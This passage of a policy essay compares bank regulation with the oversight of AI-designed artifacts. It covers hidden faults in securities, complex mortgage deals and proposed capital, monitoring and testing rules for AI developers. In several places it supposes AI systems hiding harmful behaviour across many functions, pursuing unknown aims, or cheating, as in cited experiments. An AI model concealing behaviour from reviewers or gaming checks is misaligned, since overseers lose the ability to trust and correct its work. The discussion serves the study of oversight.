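A buyer may be able to see which loans are in each security but doesn't know which types of loan are worthless. The buyer has to look for a group of types that appear together suspiciously often, and there are about 3 × 10^41 possible groups of 20. In this crude example, comparing pairs of types would be enough, since any two worthless types share 100 securities instead of the 10 or so expected by chance. But a bank with many more loans could make the overlap much less obvious and still profit from it.

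Finding the bad loans would then mean solving the *planted dense subgraph problem*, which is to tell a random network from one in which somebody has hidden a patch with too many connections. Computer scientists believe that no computer could do this in a feasible time for large networks, and some have proposed basing encryption on the problem. If they are right, no real buyer could detect the trick, although a buyer with unlimited computing power could.

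The result holds even if every transaction is public and buyers know the correct odds for ordinary loans. In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove the seller cheated even after the loans default.

This is a problem for a legibility mandate because these securities are already legible in the usual sense. Buyers can read the list of loans and the payment rule. An AI-written program could have a similar weakness. If each function were clear but the harm came from how thousands of them interacted, a reviewer who checked them one at a time would approve them all.

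Arora and colleagues prove that the trick is possible, but they don't show that any bank has used it, and they acknowledge that historical data might not reveal it. Their assumption about dense subgraphs is also a conjecture. It concerns what happens as networks grow, so it gives no estimate of how many securities a bank would need before checking became infeasible.

Zuckerman (2010), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, proposes a remedy that doesn't require anyone to find the bad loans. Sellers would follow a prescribed pattern for which loans go into which securities. Mathematicians can construct patterns that provably contain no dense patches. The seller still decides where in the pattern to put each loan, but gains little from placing the worthless ones carefully. The buyer only has to check that the seller used the pattern.

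An overseer could likewise require AI systems to write programs in a restricted form that leaves less room for hidden behaviour. But Zuckerman's guarantee covers only one kind of trick in one kind of security, and there are many more ways to hide something in a program.

### Did complex mortgage securities do worse?

*Complexity in Structured Finance* (Ghent, Torous and Valkanov, 2016) examines American securities sold between 1999 and 2007 and backed by home loans, many of them to risky borrowers. It measures a deal's complexity by the number of loan groups and securities in it, the length of its prospectus, and the number of pages describing the loans and who would be paid when. The most complex deal had 68 securities and a 391-page prospectus.

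By August 2013, 37% of the securities originally rated AAA, the top rating, had defaulted. An increase of one standard deviation in complexity, roughly the difference between an average deal and one more complex than five out of six, raised the chance of default by 6.2 percentage points. That is a relative increase of 17% (18% in the published version, *Complexity in Structured Finance*, 2019). Investors received no extra interest for this risk, which suggests they didn't notice it.

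Bad loans explain little of the difference. When the economists allowed for how many of the underlying loans ended in foreclosure, the effect on AAA securities fell only from 6.2 to 6.1 points. The trouble seems to have come from how the deals divided the money. The issuer usually owned the lowest-ranking securities, and a complicated deal could pay cash to them while the loans were still doing well, leaving less protection for AAA investors later.

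*Complexity and Loan Performance* (Furfine 2014) examined about 40,000 commercial mortgages in 334 deals and found that loans in more complex deals performed worse. The prices of the securities did not reflect this either.

These results weaken the argument that good incentives are enough. Most buyers were large institutions that had money at stake and a prospectus, yet they seem to have missed the danger. But issuers chose how complex to make each deal, so complex deals may have differed from simpler ones in ways the economists couldn't measure. Ghent and colleagues think issuers used complexity strategically, but they have no direct evidence of intent. Page counts are also a rough measure of how hard a deal is to understand, since a longer document may just disclose more.

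Investors appear to have learned only part of the lesson. *The way forward is clear for securitization*, in the trade publication GlobalCapital, describes later research in which investors penalised issuers for long prospectuses but still not for text that was hard to read.

### Where AI designs differ from bank models

An AI design can cause harm directly, while a bank's risk model only measures a risk. If a model puts a firm's probability of default at 0.5% instead of 1%, the firm is no more likely to default, and the harm comes later, if the bank's losses exceed its capital. A faulty program running a power grid can cause a blackout directly. This direct effect calls for more caution with AI designs, but it also makes many of them easier to test. Engineers can measure a chip's signal in an afternoon, while a supervisor may wait years for enough defaults to judge a credit model.

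Supervisors also know that a bank benefits from a lower capital requirement, so they can look for risk estimates that are too low. An AI system's aim in producing a design may be unknown, including whether it had any aim beyond a high score. Overseers then can't easily decide which questions to ask, and fines designed for profit-seeking managers may not influence the system at all. This makes understanding or proof more important for AI designs than for bank models.

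The difference matters less when the main worry is the company selling the design, whose motive is as plain as a bank's. An overseer of AI can also run the same system thousands of times under different conditions, which a bank supervisor cannot do with a bank's management. Vaid's experiments used such runs to find out when agents cheat.

Capital can cover a loss on a loan because the loss is a sum of money, but it can't bring back a patient who has died or remove a microbe that has spread through the sea. Limiting the financial benefit of designs that could do irreversible harm achieves little, and an overseer needs stronger evidence before release. The banking approach applies much better to an ordinary payroll program, where most of the possible harm is financial.

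A supervisor who rejects a bank's model can usually send the bank back to the standardised approach, and the bank can keep lending. If an overseer rejects an AI-designed drug for a disease with no other treatment, patients go untreated. Rejecting an AI design can therefore do much more harm than rejecting a bank's model, which counts against a strict legibility mandate. The lack of a standard alternative also makes a floor harder to set.

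Finally, AI can make designs easier to understand. The European Central Bank's review of internal models took hundreds of person-years. By contrast, a team at Anthropic, with Claude's help, posted a far shorter version of Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within five days of its release. This makes it more practical to require understandable designs, but mainly where somebody can check that the simpler version does the same job. Lean could check the shorter proof, and engineers could measure whether a simpler chip worked as well as the original. But a simplified version of a large program without a full specification might behave differently in the rare cases that worry the overseer.

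### Capital rules for AI companies

Some people want to apply bank capital rules to AI more directly. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a warning system for the AI models that developers use inside their own companies. The proposal covers the AI systems, so it would affect the designs they produce only indirectly. Developers would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a government body, which would pass the reports to groups of specialists. The controls on each model would depend on three measures.

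The first measure, *effective compute-at-risk* (ECAR), estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued the wrong aims:

ECAR = C × A × R

Here *C* is the amount of computing used to train the model. *A* is its autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry. *R* is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect, on a similar scale.

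In Mehta's example, a company uses a model as an internal research assistant. The model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and the best estimates of its autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15, for a score of about 3.2 × 10^25. Because the company has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use, the overseer takes the top of the plausible range for each factor, 0.85 and 0.25, which doubles the score to 6.4 × 10^25. That puts the model in the strictest category, which starts at 5 × 10^25.

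Mehta intends this to penalize secrecy. But in the example, disclosing the tools might not help the company much. If disclosure set autonomy at 0.70 but left reach at 0.25, the score would be 5.25 × 10^25, still in the strictest category.

The second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by how independent they are and how much access they have.

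| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The testers worked 1,680 hours, but their weighted total is below the required 1,000, so the model has had too little testing. The weights are only illustrative, but they address the main weakness in the banks' reports, where the party with the most to gain produced the numbers. Independent testing also counts for less when the testers have less access, so an hour from the government institute counts for less than an hour from the contractor, who can examine the model more closely.

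The third measure is a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently the model follows its safety rules under pressure. The example model scores 0.62, below the required 0.75, so the company would have to isolate it from most of the network, stop it from adding code to other systems until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools in the meantime.

These controls suit AI better than a financial reserve would, because they limit what a faulty model can reach. The scoring is less convincing. It penalises a company for withholding information, but a company that disclosed everything about a model nobody understood could get a fairly low ECAR score. The other two measures, autonomy and reach, would only partly make up for this, and both are relative to the rest of the industry. If the most autonomous system became twice as autonomous, the example model's autonomy score would fall from 0.70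 to 0.35 and its ECAR score would halve, although the model would be no safer.

Mehta expects companies to manipulate the measures, as banks did with risk weights, and responds by borrowing the idea of the output floor. Trained evaluators would score autonomy and reach using standard tables, and companies would publish the result beside their own figures. Regulators can check a standard risk weight against decades of loan losses, but nobody has a similar record linking autonomy scores to damage.

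Mehta acknowledges several of these limits. AI capability has no balance sheet to audit, it can change within weeks, and no central bank can step in if the safeguards fail. The measures could create false confidence, so Mehta wants to test them in voluntary trials first.

Monitoring the whole industry may be the most useful idea to borrow. Mehta's government body would look for problems that appear at several companies, such as the same trick defeating the safeguards of two models. This could also help with AI-designed artifacts. If hundreds of companies use one AI system to write their software, a flaw in that system could put the same fault into all of their programs, and a reviewer who sees one program at a time might dismiss it as an isolated mistake.

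A simpler suggestion is to make AI companies hold larger financial reserves for models that nobody can explain. In one version, the reserve would be 1 to 3% of revenue for a narrow system whose outputs are mostly formally verified, 5 to 10% for a general model that has passed outside tests, and 20 to 35% or more for a powerful black box. A company with $10 billion in revenue would need to hold $100 million to $300 million for the narrow system and at least $2 billion for the black box. This difference would give it a strong reason to spend money on verification.

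These percentages are illustrations and are not based on an estimate of likely losses. Revenue is a poor guide to harm, since a start-up with a dangerous microbe but only one customer would have to reserve almost nothing. A company could also raise its share of verified outputs by proving trivial things about them, much as a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order.

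Insurance is an alternative to reserves, since an insurer can charge more for risky designs or demand safeguards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this has considerable potential for advanced AI. It finds little evidence that the major developers are "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay for the harm they cause. If they can pay, compulsory reserves would add little except in disasters too large for any company to cover. Reserves might be more useful for small companies that sell AI-designed products.

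### What could replace legibility for each kind of design

The right substitute for legibility depends on the artifact. In the table, asterisks mark entries inferred from the evidence. The other entries describe existing practice or follow directly from cases and sources discussed earlier.

| Artifact | What legibility could mean | Best substitute | Is there a standard design for a floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
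| Software | A reviewer can follow each part and how the parts fit together | A checked proof if a full specification exists; otherwise secret tests and gradual release* | Sometimes an older program, but somebody has to maintain it* |
| Mathematical proof | A mathematician can explain why the theorem is true | A computer-checked proof of a statement that experts have read | None needed, because a proof is either valid or not* |
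| Physical structure or chip | An engineer can say what each feature does and when the design would fail* | Measurements across the full range of conditions, including the worst ones* | Yes for building loads; for chips, usually only a conventional layout to compare* |
| Drug or protein | Researchers know how it works well enough to predict side effects* | Laboratory tests, then clinical trials | Often none for a new target; otherwise an existing treatment to compare* |
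| Trained model | A reviewer can say for which inputs its output will be badly wrong | Independent tests on new data, with questions aimed at known conflicts of interest* | Yes for banks' credit models; usually none for general AI systems* |
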